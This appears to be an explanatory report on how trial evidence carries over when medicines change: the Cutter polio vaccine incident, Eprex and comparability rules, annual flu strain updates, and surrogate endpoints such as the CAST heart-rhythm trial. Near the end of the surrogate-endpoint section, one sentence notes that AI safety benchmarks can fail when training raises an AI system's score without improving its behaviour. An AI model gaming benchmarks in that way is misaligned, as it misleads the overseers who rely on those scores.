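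In *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1956), Cornfield, Halperin and Moore described and then criticized Salk's theory of how long formaldehyde needed to inactivate the virus. Technicians measured how infectious the fluid was by diluting samples until only half the cell cultures exposed to them became infected. At the start, half a millilitre could still infect half the cultures after a millionfold dilution, so each millilitre held about two million infectious doses. In the paper's example, formaldehyde then cuts the number by a factor of about 250 a day, leaving one infectious dose in each half millilitre after two and a half days. A graph of infectivity against time is called an inactivation curve, and on a logarithmic scale this one is a straight line.

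After that point the routine measurements no longer worked, because most half-millilitre samples would contain no live virus. Salk extrapolated from the earlier measurements that, if the virus kept dying at the same rate, there would be one infectious dose in 125 million millilitres by day six. Salk and colleagues had written that treating the virus for three times as long as it took to reach the limit of measurement "guarantees absolute safety".

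The extrapolation assumes that formaldehyde reaches every virus particle equally well. Suppose one particle in 100 million sits inside a scrap of kidney tissue that formaldehyde can't penetrate. For two and a half days the curve looks straight, because the exposed particles far outnumber the protected ones. Then it flattens, and one infectious dose remains in every 50 millilitres however long the treatment lasts. That would leave about 4,000 infectious doses in 200,000 one-millilitre injections.

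Filtering was supposed to remove such scraps. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book by the vaccine researcher Paul Offit, Treanor (2006) singles out the switch to glass filters as a "seemingly trivial process change" with enormous consequences. A filter that lets more debris through leaves more virus particles shielded from inactivation.

Production records were also evidence against the assumption that inactivation followed a straight line. Cornfield and colleagues looked at 104 single-type batches from one manufacturer, twelve of which still contained live virus after treatment that should have made them safe. They compared the early inactivation curves of those twelve with the curves of seventeen batches that had passed and found no difference, so the part of the curve that a company could measure did not show which batches were dangerous. In 26 of the 29 batches, the decline was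 already slowing, which made a straight line too optimistic.

### How often a test misses live virus

Safety therefore depended on testing the treated vaccine. Technicians put samples on living cells, which live virus would damage, and injected monkeys to see whether they developed polio. If live particles are scattered at random through the vaccine at *c* per litre, and technicians test *V* litres, the sample will contain *cV* particles on average. The probability that it contains none is:

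**Chance of missing the contamination = e^(−cV)**

As an illustration, take a lot with one live particle per litre. A one-litre test will miss the contamination 37% of the time. Yet 200,000 doses of one millilitre would contain about 200 live particles, nearly all of them in different doses. The formula gives these results for other volumes:

| Volume tested | Chance of a miss at 1 particle per litre | Chance of a miss at 5 particles per litre |
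|---|---|---|
| 50 ml | 95% | 78% |
| 500 ml | 61% | 8% |
| 1 litre | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2.5 litres | 8% | 0.0004% |

Before the incident, companies had to test each virus type in at least five tubes of living cells, repeat the tube test on the combined vaccine and inject at least eighteen monkeys. UPI's outline gives the minimum number of tubes but not the volume of vaccine. Even at a generous 10 millilitres per tube, five tubes would hold only 50 millilitres, the amount in the table's top row.

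By 1956 companies had to run two 500-millilitre tests on each virus type, three days apart, and test another 1,500 millilitres of the combined vaccine. If one type had five live particles per litre and the other two had none, about one lot in 1,800 would pass all the cell tests. This figure accounts for the combined vaccine diluting the contaminated type to a third of its strength. *Title 21 CFR 630* of the Code of Federal Regulations later required each cell test to cover the equivalent of at least 1,500 human doses.

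These figures assume that a single particle always infects the test cells. Cornfield and colleagues cite estimates from electron microscopy that only one particle in 30 to 60 may infect them, which would make every test far less sensitive than it appears. But a single particle is also unlikely to paralyse a child, so a test needs only to be at least as sensitive to the virus as a child is. Retests of Cutter's vaccine provide some evidence that the tests could meet this standard. Laboratories examined 16 of the 17 filling lots, the sub-lots Cutter made for bottling. They found live virus in all six lots that investigators had linked to an excess of polio, and in two others.

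Testing each lot separately has another weakness. If a company's lots all contain one particle per litre, 37% of them will pass a one-litre test, though they are as contaminated as the 63% that fail. Only the failures reveal the problem, and the government was not seeing them. Cornfield and colleagues proposed approving a lot only if it belonged to an unbroken run of lots that had passed. With tests of 4.5 litres, a run of twenty would give about 99% confidence that no more than five doses in 100,000 contained a live particle.

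Even the 1954 trial would have broken such a rule, because it used two lots made between others that had tested positive. However, experts who later reread the slides concluded that all four had been free of live virus.

### How case reports exposed the fault

On 25 April 1955 the Public Health Service heard that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after an injection of Cutter vaccine. Five similar reports came from California the next day. Some of these areas had little other polio, and paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. On 27 April the surgeon general asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour.

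The next day the Public Health Service set up a surveillance unit in Atlanta to investigate every reported case of polio. Its epidemiologists used local rates from the previous five years to estimate how many cases to expect among the first- and second-graders who received each company's vaccine at the Foundation's clinics. They expected 5 cases among the children given Cutter's vaccine and counted 35. Lilly's vaccine had gone to about eight times as many of these children, and among them the unit expected 24 cases and counted 29. The estimates were crude because polio varies so much from year to year, but chance could hardly explain Cutter's sevenfold excess.

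The pattern of paralysis was further evidence against the Cutter vaccine. Of the 55 paralysed Cutter recipients with complete records, 43 had first lost the use of the injected limb. The proportion was similar in monkeys that researchers had deliberately infected by injection. Only one of ten Lilly recipients showed this pattern. Cases then appeared among the parents and siblings of vaccinated children, after about the interval expected if the children had infected them.

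Investigators also considered whether the injections were triggering paralysis in children who had already caught polio naturally. If so, the extra cases should have appeared where polio was circulating, such as the southern states, where many children had received Lilly's vaccine. Instead, they appeared in places like Idaho, where there was almost no other polio. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 88 cases in Idaho for April to June 1955, compared with a typical 11, and attributes 84 of the 88 to the vaccine.

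Batch numbers, which had helped doctors at Devonport, narrowed the search further. In *A Summary of Data on Cases of Poliomyelitis*, Nathanson and Hall (1955) could trace 70 of the vaccinated patients to specific production lots. Two lots, which supplied less than a third of the Cutter injections, accounted for 51 of the 70.

### Why the counts differ

By October 1955 Nathanson and Hall had listed 204 cases, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine. Another 105 were relatives of vaccinated children, and 20 had caught polio through other contacts. The total had passed 250 cases by the time Nathanson and Langmuir published their full investigation, *The Cutter Incident* (1963).

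Published figures differ partly because they were counted at different dates and some include patients who were never paralysed. The much larger figures are estimates of exposure, infection or mild illness. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* estimates that 220,000 or more people were exposed, about 120,000 who received contaminated doses and 100,000 of their household contacts. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* gives the same 220,000 as the number of infections. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives 70,000 mild cases, which must also be an estimate, because nobody diagnosed tens of thousands of patients in 1955 and mild polio looks like many other childhood illnesses. The counts of paralysis and death are much more reliable and mostly agree, with about 160 to 200 people paralysed or disabled and 10 or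 11 dead.

Cornfield and colleagues compared this harm with the vaccine's benefit. Cutter's vaccine led to about 40 paralytic cases for every 100,000 people injected, including cases among their contacts. In 1954, a fairly typical epidemic year, paralytic polio had struck about 50 in every 100,000 children aged five to nine in the trial areas, and they assumed the vaccine would prevent at least half of such cases. Cutter's vaccine therefore probably caused more paralysis in its first year than it could have prevented. The balance might look better over a lifetime, since about 800 people in 100,000 developed polio by the age of 24. But the statisticians doubted that any community would, or should, accept a vaccine that raised the number of paralysed children this year in return for fewer later.

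### Cutter or the requirements?

In May 1955, while government scientists were still touring the factories, UPI wrote that the vaccine could not contain live virus if a company followed the minimum requirements "to the letter". This implied that someone at Cutter had hurried or been careless.

Salk still believed something similar in 1958, when the families of two paralysed children, Anne Gottsdanker and Randy Phipps, sued Cutter. Time's *Medicine* column followed the trial. In a 142-page deposition, Salk insisted that formaldehyde killed the virus at a predictable rate and that manufacturers could have made safe vaccine every time, though he did not openly criticise Cutter. Wendell Stanley, a Nobel prizewinning virologist, had often seen the virus depart from Salk's straight line, including in large vaccine factories. He testified that, in hindsight, the old tests were "grossly inadequate".

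*Time* reported that the jury decided, by ten votes to two, that Cutter had not been negligent under the conditions of the time. It still awarded damages, by eleven to one, because the company had sold a vaccine that caused the disease it was meant to prevent. Cutter appealed, pointing out that the leaflet in its boxes described the vaccine as prepared in accordance with the government's requirements. The California District Court of Appeal observed in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960) that the leaflet had left out the word "minimum", and it upheld the awards, so a company could pass the regulator's conformity check and still be liable for the result.

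The strongest evidence that something was worse at Cutter is that other companies worked under the same requirements without causing an outbreak on this scale. Nearly five million people received vaccine from the other four manufacturers whose products were in use by early May, and about 20 of them developed paralytic polio within a month or so, many probably by coincidence.

But the other manufacturers had trouble too. When the Public Health Service finally saw their full records, it learned that live virus "not infrequently" turned up after treatment should have finished. Two companies had recently begun to get inconsistent results after long runs of good lots. Wyeth's vaccine came under suspicion, with 11 cases against an expected 2, and Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall investigated certain lots of it separately in *The Wyeth Problem* (1955).

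According to Time's *Medicine* (1955), the Public Health Service's *Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine Produced by the Cutter Laboratories* (1955) attributed the contamination to inadequate inactivation, which the government's own safety tests had missed because of "fundamental weaknesses". The investigators could not find the exact reasons for the contamination. The surgeon general said there was no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners.

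Cutter may have departed from the requirements without anyone detecting it, but the evidence mainly suggests that the requirements themselves were inadequate. No investigator showed that whatever Cutter did differently was forbidden, and the prescribed tests were too small to detect live virus reliably. The 1954 trial had shown that properly inactivated vaccine prevents polio. Neither the trial nor the review of records showed that a company following the requirements would produce such vaccine every time. Process validation is meant to establish this.

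### The new requirements

On 7 May the surgeon general recommended suspending polio vaccinations across the country. Teams of scientists then inspected the manufacturers one by one, and on 27 May all six companies accepted amended requirements. They had to test larger samples, take samples in a uniform way, and test for live virus again after filling the final containers, in case contamination had entered late. The requirements were officially only guides, but the Public Health Service planned to turn them into binding regulations.

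It also changed what its own staff looked at. By July a government scientist was working with each of the six manufacturers, and the committee that approved each lot gave as much weight to a plant's record of consistent production as to the lot's own test results. Officials wanted to learn what the companies' tests could detect, not merely repeat them. For example, they wanted to know how long technicians had to watch a cell culture before they could trust a negative result.

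Between 26 May 1955 and the end of the year, companies released 37.5 million millilitres of vaccine, and Cornfield and colleagues knew of no polio cases that it had caused. They could not tell how much the stricter tests had contributed, because manufacturers had improved their processes at the same time.

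## Epoetin and influenza vaccine: how far a trial result carries when manufacturing changes

The polio vaccine that went on sale in 1955 differed slightly from the vaccine in the 1954 trial. Companies keep changing how they make most medicines after the trials end. They move to bigger tanks, switch suppliers or open a second factory. The trial result applies to the new product only if the change made no difference that matters to patients, and for some medicines laboratory tests can't show whether it did.

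### Why the process is part of the product

An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms, and a chemist can confirm that tablets from a new factory contain the same compound as before. Biological medicines, which companies make using living cells or organisms, are much harder to check. Epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone erythropoietin, is a chain of 165 amino acids that has to fold into the right shape. Hamster cells grown in tanks make the chain and attach sugars to it. The sugars vary from one molecule to the next, so a batch is a mixture of closely related molecules, plus traces of impurities that purification didn't remove.

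Manufacturers can measure many properties of such a mixture but not all of them, and they often don't know which ones affect patients. People in the industry say that "the process is the product", because the best available description of a vial's contents includes how the manufacturer made them. Regulators long took the same view. FDA's *Demonstration of Comparability of Human Biological Products, Including Therapeutic Biotechnology-derived Products* (1996) notes that in the past a biological product was "often defined by its manufacturing process", which was one reason the agency had licensed the factory as well as the medicine.

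### Eprex and the 1998 formulation change

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, which stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. People with chronic kidney disease often make too little of it and become anaemic. Epoetin went on sale in the late 1980s and became the standard treatment for this anaemia. In *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy*, Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004) counted only three reports between 1988 and 1998 of epoetin patients who had developed antibodies and pure red cell aplasia. In this condition, the bone marrow almost stops making red cells.

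Then French doctors found 13 such patients within three years. *Pure red-cell aplasia and antierythropoietin antibodies in patients treated with recombinant erythropoietin* (Casadevall, Nataf and colleagues, 2002) reports that serum from these patients stopped normal bone marrow cells from forming colonies of red cells. Adding more epoetin reversed the effect, which showed that antibodies in the serum were blocking the hormone. Such antibodies also neutralise any erythropoietin the patient's body still makes, so the treatment could leave people worse off than before and dependent on transfusions.

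Twelve of the 13 had taken Eprex, a brand of epoetin that Johnson & Johnson sold only outside the United States. Eprex originally contained albumin, a protein from human blood, to keep the epoetin stable. In 1998 the company replaced the albumin in most countries with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like stabiliser, because albumin could in theory carry infections such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The active ingredient stayed the same.

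Boven, Stryker and colleagues (2005), in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, found 206 cases of the disease among kidney patients who had taken Eprex, using reports Johnson & Johnson had received by June 2004. The company funded the study and employed some of its authors. The researchers knew how the patient had taken the drug in 201 cases, and in all of these the patient had received at least some of it by injection under the skin. There were no cases among patients who received Eprex only into a vein, in about 870,000 patient-years of treatment.

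Investigators found no manufacturing irregularity that could explain the cases, so an inspector who compared batch records with procedures would probably have passed the product. But when technicians separated the ingredients in prefilled syringes, they found compounds from the rubber stoppers, apparently drawn out by polysorbate 80. In mice, these compounds strengthened the immune response to an unrelated protein, as a vaccine adjuvant does.

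Neither the stoppers nor the stabiliser seems to have been dangerous alone. The company had used uncoated stoppers since 1994, and the albumin formulation did not extract the compounds. Rival products contained polysorbates but had coated stoppers, and technicians found no rubber compounds in those. Boven and colleagues compared the rates for 2001 to 2003, when several forms of Eprex were on sale together:

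| Form of Eprex injected under the skin | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate, syringe with uncoated stopper | 142 | 308,232 | 4.61 |
| Polysorbate, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 38,608 | 0.26 |
| Polysorbate, vial | 1 | 27,794 | 0.36 |
| Albumin | 2 | 42,305 | 0.47 |

The rate with uncoated stoppers was 17 times the rate with coated ones. This ratio is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3 to 707) because the coated group had only one case. It also depends on how Boven and colleagues classified 25 patients who had used both kinds of syringe in the year before the drug stopped working. They counted all 25 under uncoated stoppers. Leaving out patients with mixed exposure lowers the ratio only to 15, but counting all 25 under coated stoppers would reverse the result. That classification seems unlikely to be right, since patients took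 about nine months on average to develop the condition and many could have begun reacting to the old syringes before they switched.

A competing explanation is that epoetin without albumin was less stable and its molecules clumped together when syringes got warm, which made an immune reaction more likely. Two case reports, *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* and *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)*, describe both theories without choosing between them. The low rates in vials and coated syringes count against instability as the whole cause, because those products also contained polysorbate. Bad storage fits either theory, though, since heat also draws more material out of the rubber. *Pure red cell aplasia induced by erythropoiesis-stimulating agents*, a review for kidney specialists,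 concludes that the mechanism "remains unconfirmed".

The company and regulators reduced the problem without establishing its cause. Distributors kept the syringes colder, and doctors began giving Eprex into a vein. In December 2002 European authorities ruled out injecting it under the skin in kidney patients, and in April 2003 coated syringe stoppers replaced the last uncoated ones. Bennett and colleagues report that the incidence fell by more than 80%, but the measures overlapped too much to tell which of them worked.

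A new trial of the 1998 formulation would probably have missed the danger. Even with the worst syringes, the condition affected only about one patient in 2,200 for each year of treatment. The formula for the chance of missing live virus in a vaccine sample also applies here. A trial that treated 1,000 patients for a year would have had a 63% chance of including no cases, and lowering that chance to 5% would have required about 6,500 patients. A laboratory search for rubber compounds would have cost much less, but someone would have had to think of looking for them.

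### When a changed medicine needs a new trial

Regulators don't ask for a new efficacy trial after every manufacturing change, which would make even small improvements very expensive. They ask the company to show comparability, meaning that the new product is similar enough to the old one for the earlier trial results to apply. The company usually tests batches from the old and new processes side by side. The FDA's 1996 guidance matches the evidence to the change:

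| Change or finding | Evidence the company may need |
|---|---|
| New factory, cell stock or purification method for the active ingredient | Extensive laboratory analysis and tests of biological activity |
| New storage container or filling site | Perhaps only the usual release tests and data on shelf life |
| New formulation | Perhaps a study of how the body absorbs and clears each version |
| A difference that could affect patients, or tests too insensitive to rule one out | Often a new clinical study |

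The FDA did not regulate Eprex, but under this scheme replacing albumin would have been a formulation change. An absorption study would not reveal an immune reaction that takes months to develop. The table also sorts changes by the part the company alters, but the leading explanation for the Eprex cases is that a new stabiliser reacted with an old stopper.

Regulators and drug companies from several regions jointly wrote ICH Q5E, an international guideline that came into force in Europe in June 2005. Its text appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005). Under the guideline, the products made before and after a manufacturing change must be "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any remaining differences will do no harm. Passing the routine release tests is generally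 not enough, because companies choose those tests to confirm everyday quality, not to describe the product fully.

What happens next depends on the results:

- If sensitive tests show that the products are highly similar, laboratory data alone can be enough.
- If the tests find a difference but the company can justify why it should be harmless, the products still count as comparable.
- If the tests could have missed something important, the company should consider better tests, or studies in animals or people.
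- If the tests find a difference that might harm patients or weaken the drug, more laboratory data are unlikely to help, and the company should consider animal or clinical studies.

A "bridging study" collects just enough new data to carry the old results over to the new product, and it can be much smaller than the original trials. In deciding whether to run one, companies have to consider the risk of immune reactions, including whether patients take the drug for a long time, whether they inject it under the skin, and whether it resembles a protein the body makes itself, all of which applied to Eprex.

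Companies also have to watch for drift, since a series of small changes can add up to a large one even if each version is highly similar to the one before. Improvements can break comparability too. Regulators may welcome a purer product that seems likely to work significantly better, but the old trial results no longer apply to it accurately.

The manufacturer runs the comparison and argues its case, but the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. American regulations specify which changes a company must report and which need approval in advance.

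### Influenza vaccine

Flu vaccine seems to be an exception to these rules. Because the virus mutates, manufacturers replace one or more of the vaccine's strains in most years and sell the new version without a new efficacy trial. The strains supply the active ingredient, so replacing them is a more fundamental change than the one Johnson & Johnson made to Eprex.

The World Health Organization recommends strains for each hemisphere's flu season, and regulators and companies use its advice to develop and license the vaccine (WHO, *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition*, 2026). In March 2026 the FDA's outside advisers unanimously endorsed the strains for the coming northern winter, including a new version of the H3N2 virus called subclade K. The final decision lay with the FDA's commissioner, according to *FDA vaccine advisers recommend adding subclade K to fall shots*,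 from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service. Manufacturers could then file what the FDA calls a strain change supplement to their existing licences.

There is no time for a full trial of each updated flu vaccine. Experts choose the strains in February or March because production takes six months, according to CIDRAP's *FDA official proposes ‘impossible’ standards for vaccine testing*. A trial would have to run through a flu season to count infections, and the vaccine could be out of date by the time the trial ended.

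Regulators accept the yearly change of strain partly because manufacturers grow, inactivate and purify each new strain in much the same way as the last, and have years of safety records for the method. When Moderna developed a flu vaccine that instead uses mRNA, genetic instructions for making a viral protein, it ran a trial in about 40,800 adults aged 50 or over. Gounder (2026) reports in *This season's flu shot is a partial match again* that 2.0% of those who received the new vaccine caught flu, against 2.8% of those who received a standard one. The FDA approved the new vaccine in August 2026, but Moderna still has to confirm the benefit in people aged 65 and over.

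Researchers can also measure antibodies, which serve as a surrogate endpoint. They dilute a vaccinated person's serum step by step until it no longer blocks the virus. The more they can dilute it before that happens, the more antibody it contains. In summer 2026 Jesse Bloom's laboratory in Seattle tested 355 blood samples against 148 recent strains. Antibodies were less effective at blocking newer H1N1 viruses with one particular mutation, especially in people younger than about 25. A vaccine with the same H1N1 strain as the upcoming American vaccine still increased antibodies against those viruses, though by less in some people. Gounder warns that antibody levels measured in a laboratory aren't the same as protection.

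Researchers estimate each season how well the vaccine protected people in practice. They usually test patients who seek care for a cough or fever, then compare vaccination among those who have flu and those who have something else. Suppose 30% of the flu patients and 40% of the others had been vaccinated. The odds of vaccination are 30 to 70 among the flu patients and 40 to 60 among the others. The ratio of these odds is 0.64, so the estimated effectiveness is 1 − 0.64, or 36%. The estimate can be biased because nobody assigns these patients to vaccination at random.

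The system can fail when the virus changes after experts have chosen the strains. Subclade K emerged too late for the 2025–26 vaccine and made up 93% of the H3N2 viruses that American laboratories characterised that season. Gounder gives an interim effectiveness of roughly 30% to 40% against clinic visits and hospital stays, compared with 63% to 66% in adults against the better-matched influenza B. Manufacturing can also cause a mismatch, because H3N2 viruses sometimes mutate while growing in hens' eggs. The first good estimate of effectiveness usually arrives in February, so it mostly helps with the next vaccine.

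In a 2025 memo quoted in NOTUS's *FDA’s Vaccine Upheaval Has Pharma Worried About the Flu Shot*, Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, called this arrangement an "evidence-based catastrophe" that relied on "poor surrogate assays". The law professor Dorit Reiss agreed that updated vaccines get minimal testing, but told CIDRAP that demanding more would make an annual vaccine almost impossible to approve. Prasad is right that antibody tests and observational studies are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but manufacturers have changed strains many times and researchers have measured the results. When an updated vaccine fails, it usually protects fewer people than hoped, which the yearly studies are designed to detect. Johnson & Johnson had no comparable record of earlier stabiliser changes, and the harm was rare and slow to appear.

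### Why trials depend on manufacturing control

A trial result applies to the particular material that patients received. To show that a later product is comparable, the company has to know how it made that material and be able to make it again. When the FDA issued its main GMP regulations in 1978, it said that they covered drugs still under investigation and that companies should document and control their processes during development.

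The agency later relaxed this for the earliest trials. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Investigational New Drugs* (2008) exempts most drugs for phase 1 trials from the detailed rules in Part 211. For instance, a company need not fully validate its process when it may make only one small batch and the drug may not advance past phase 1. The law's general requirement for good manufacturing practice still applies, and the FDA can stop a trial if poor manufacturing puts volunteers at risk. The detailed rules take effect once the drug is ready for phase 2. OncLive (2026) reports that the FDA restated this position in January 2026 for cell and gene therapies.

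During consultation on the 2008 rule, one commenter objected that trial results would be meaningless if companies could not reproduce or document their phase 1 material. The FDA replied that its guidance and its review of each trial application would provide enough control. The FDA's *CGMP for Phase 1 Investigational Drugs* (2008) recommends that manufacturers follow written procedures, record the process in enough detail to repeat it, and note the reason for every change. They should also keep a sample of each batch, where possible twice the amount that most release tests require, for at least two years after the trial ends. If a later version behaves differently, a laboratory can compare it with what the volunteers received.

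Suppose a company makes half its trial supply by process A and half by process B. The drug from A prevents 60% of heart attacks and the drug from B prevents none, so the trial finds that the drug prevents about 30%. If the company recorded which patients received which batches, it can discover the difference. Without those records, it might choose B for commercial production because B is cheaper, and sell a useless drug based on a successful trial.

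Gaps in records also hampered the Eprex investigation. Boven and colleagues linked 182 cases to syringes with uncoated stoppers, but in 46 of them they had to assume the patient had used a syringe and not a vial, based on what was on sale in the patient's country. They could not classify another 12 cases.

AI developers also replace and modify their models often, and "the same AI product" is harder to define than "the same medicine". If there is good evidence that one model is safe, what would have to stay the same for that evidence to apply to the next model: the training data, the training method, the safeguards, the model's abilities, or the way people use it?

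## Heart-rhythm drugs and anthrax treatments: evidence from stand-ins for the real outcome

Researchers use antibody levels to judge a new flu vaccine because counting infections would take too long. Many drug trials also use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the real outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes or tumour size in place of survival. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), between 17% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate. Surrogates are better than no outcome evidence, but how much better depends on whether they predict what happens to patients.

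### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Many survivors have extra beats, in which one of the main pumping chambers contracts before it has filled. Patients often don't notice them, but by the 1980s doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also knew that an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, and this explained the higher risk. Leefmann's *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (2021) quotes a passage linking between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to arrhythmias. Suppressing the extra beats seemed an obvious way to save lives.

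Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed arrhythmias well. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor thought the benefit outweighed the risk, but doctors prescribed them much more widely. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

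Leefmann retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and drug companies organised to decide whether trials of these drugs had to count deaths or could count extra beats. In Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the panel had company support and prevented critical discussion. The FDA accepted extra beats as the endpoint, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed them suppressed.

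The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research body, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to settle the matter. The trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats subsided. *Preliminary report* (1989) says that they did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only those patients, for whom a drug had already succeeded by the surrogate measure, were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo.

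In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final analysis, whose totals appear in Journal Watch (1991), covered an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
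| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor with 40 such patients would have expected one or two deaths without the drugs and about three with them, a difference too small to notice in one practice. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so they would not have alerted doctors to the danger either.

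The investigators continued with moricizine alone and recruited patients at higher risk. They stopped the trial early again because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit was unlikely, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

As with the diabetes drug phenformin, perfect manufacturing could not have prevented these deaths, because the intended ingredient caused them at the intended dose.

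*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors have wrongly extended that warning to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial never studied.

### What it takes to validate a surrogate

Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients. But a badly scarred heart may cause both the extra beats and the death, and a drug that removes the beats leaves the scar. The drug may also do harm that the monitor doesn't record. The correlation between extra beats and death is therefore not enough to show that removing the beats prevents deaths.

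In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* sets it out as four conditions:

- The treatment improves the outcome that matters.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
- Once the analysis takes the surrogate into account, the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome.

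An invented example shows how the last condition works. There are three groups of 1,000 patients. One group receives a placebo, one receives drug A and one receives drug B. Each drug reduces the number of patients with a high level of some blood marker from 500 to 100.

| Group | Deaths among high-marker patients | Deaths among low-marker patients | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 |
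| Drug A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 110 |
| Drug B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 165 |

The marker captures all of drug A's effect on the risk of death, so once a patient's marker level is known, knowing whether the patient took the drug doesn't improve the estimate of that risk. Drug B improves the marker just as much, and in every group patients with low levels do better than patients with high ones. But at either level, people on drug B die more often than people on placebo, so the drug must also do harm that the marker doesn't reflect. A trial that measured only the marker would show the same result for both drugs.

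Few real surrogates capture all of a treatment's effect, and statisticians have found other problems with the test. A surrogate can appear to meet the fourth condition just because the trial had too few patients to detect a remaining effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that a surrogate can meet the conditions even if the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are not causally linked, because the analysis ignores causes that the surrogate and the outcome share.

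Statisticians now usually compare many trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, distinguish between two levels of evidence. At the patient level, the question is whether people with a better surrogate result also do better. At the trial level, it is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Suppose four trials of different drugs measured two markers, and each drug happened to lower both by the same amount. For marker A, the drugs acted on one disease, and for marker B, on another:

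| Trial | Fall in the marker | Fall in deaths, marker A's disease | Fall in deaths, marker B's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% | −7% (a rise) |
| 3 | 30% | 16% | 9% |
| 4 | 40% | 19% | −4% (a rise) |

R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. It is 0.98 for marker A and 0.06 for marker B. If a fifth drug lowers marker A by 25%, the line predicts about 12% fewer deaths. Because this prediction is uncertain, the drug would have to lower marker A by at least about 14% before we could be reasonably confident that it prevented any deaths. Weir and Taylor call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. No fall in marker B would justify a prediction.

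A surrogate that works for one disease or type of drug can fail for another. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) notes that the time before a cancer grows or spreads predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. Fluoride made bones denser, but patients had more fractures, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. The FDA nevertheless accepted bone density as a surrogate for trials of osteoporosis drugs in December 2025, after a project that began in 2013 and drew on decades of existing trials. That decision is consistent with the fluoride result as long as future drugs strengthen bone the way most of the drugs in those trials did.

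Regulators accept many surrogates on much less evidence. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published analysis that pooled trials to test the link with patients' outcomes, though some of these may still be good surrogates. Only three of the other 15 had consistently strong links. FAS's *Confirming Hope* reports that in cancer, just one of 15 validation studies by the FDA found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival.

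Machine learning makes it easy to produce new candidate stand-ins. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Even if the model is accurate in untreated patients, it will misjudge a drug that changes the risk of heart failure in a way the recording doesn't show. AI safety benchmarks can fail for a similar reason if training improves an AI system's score without improving how the system behaves in use.

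### Accelerated approval

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, which allows it to approve drugs based on surrogates that haven't been fully validated. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must run a confirmatory trial after approval, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that this trial be under way before approval and makes companies report on its progress about every six months. The company must still meet all the usual manufacturing rules.

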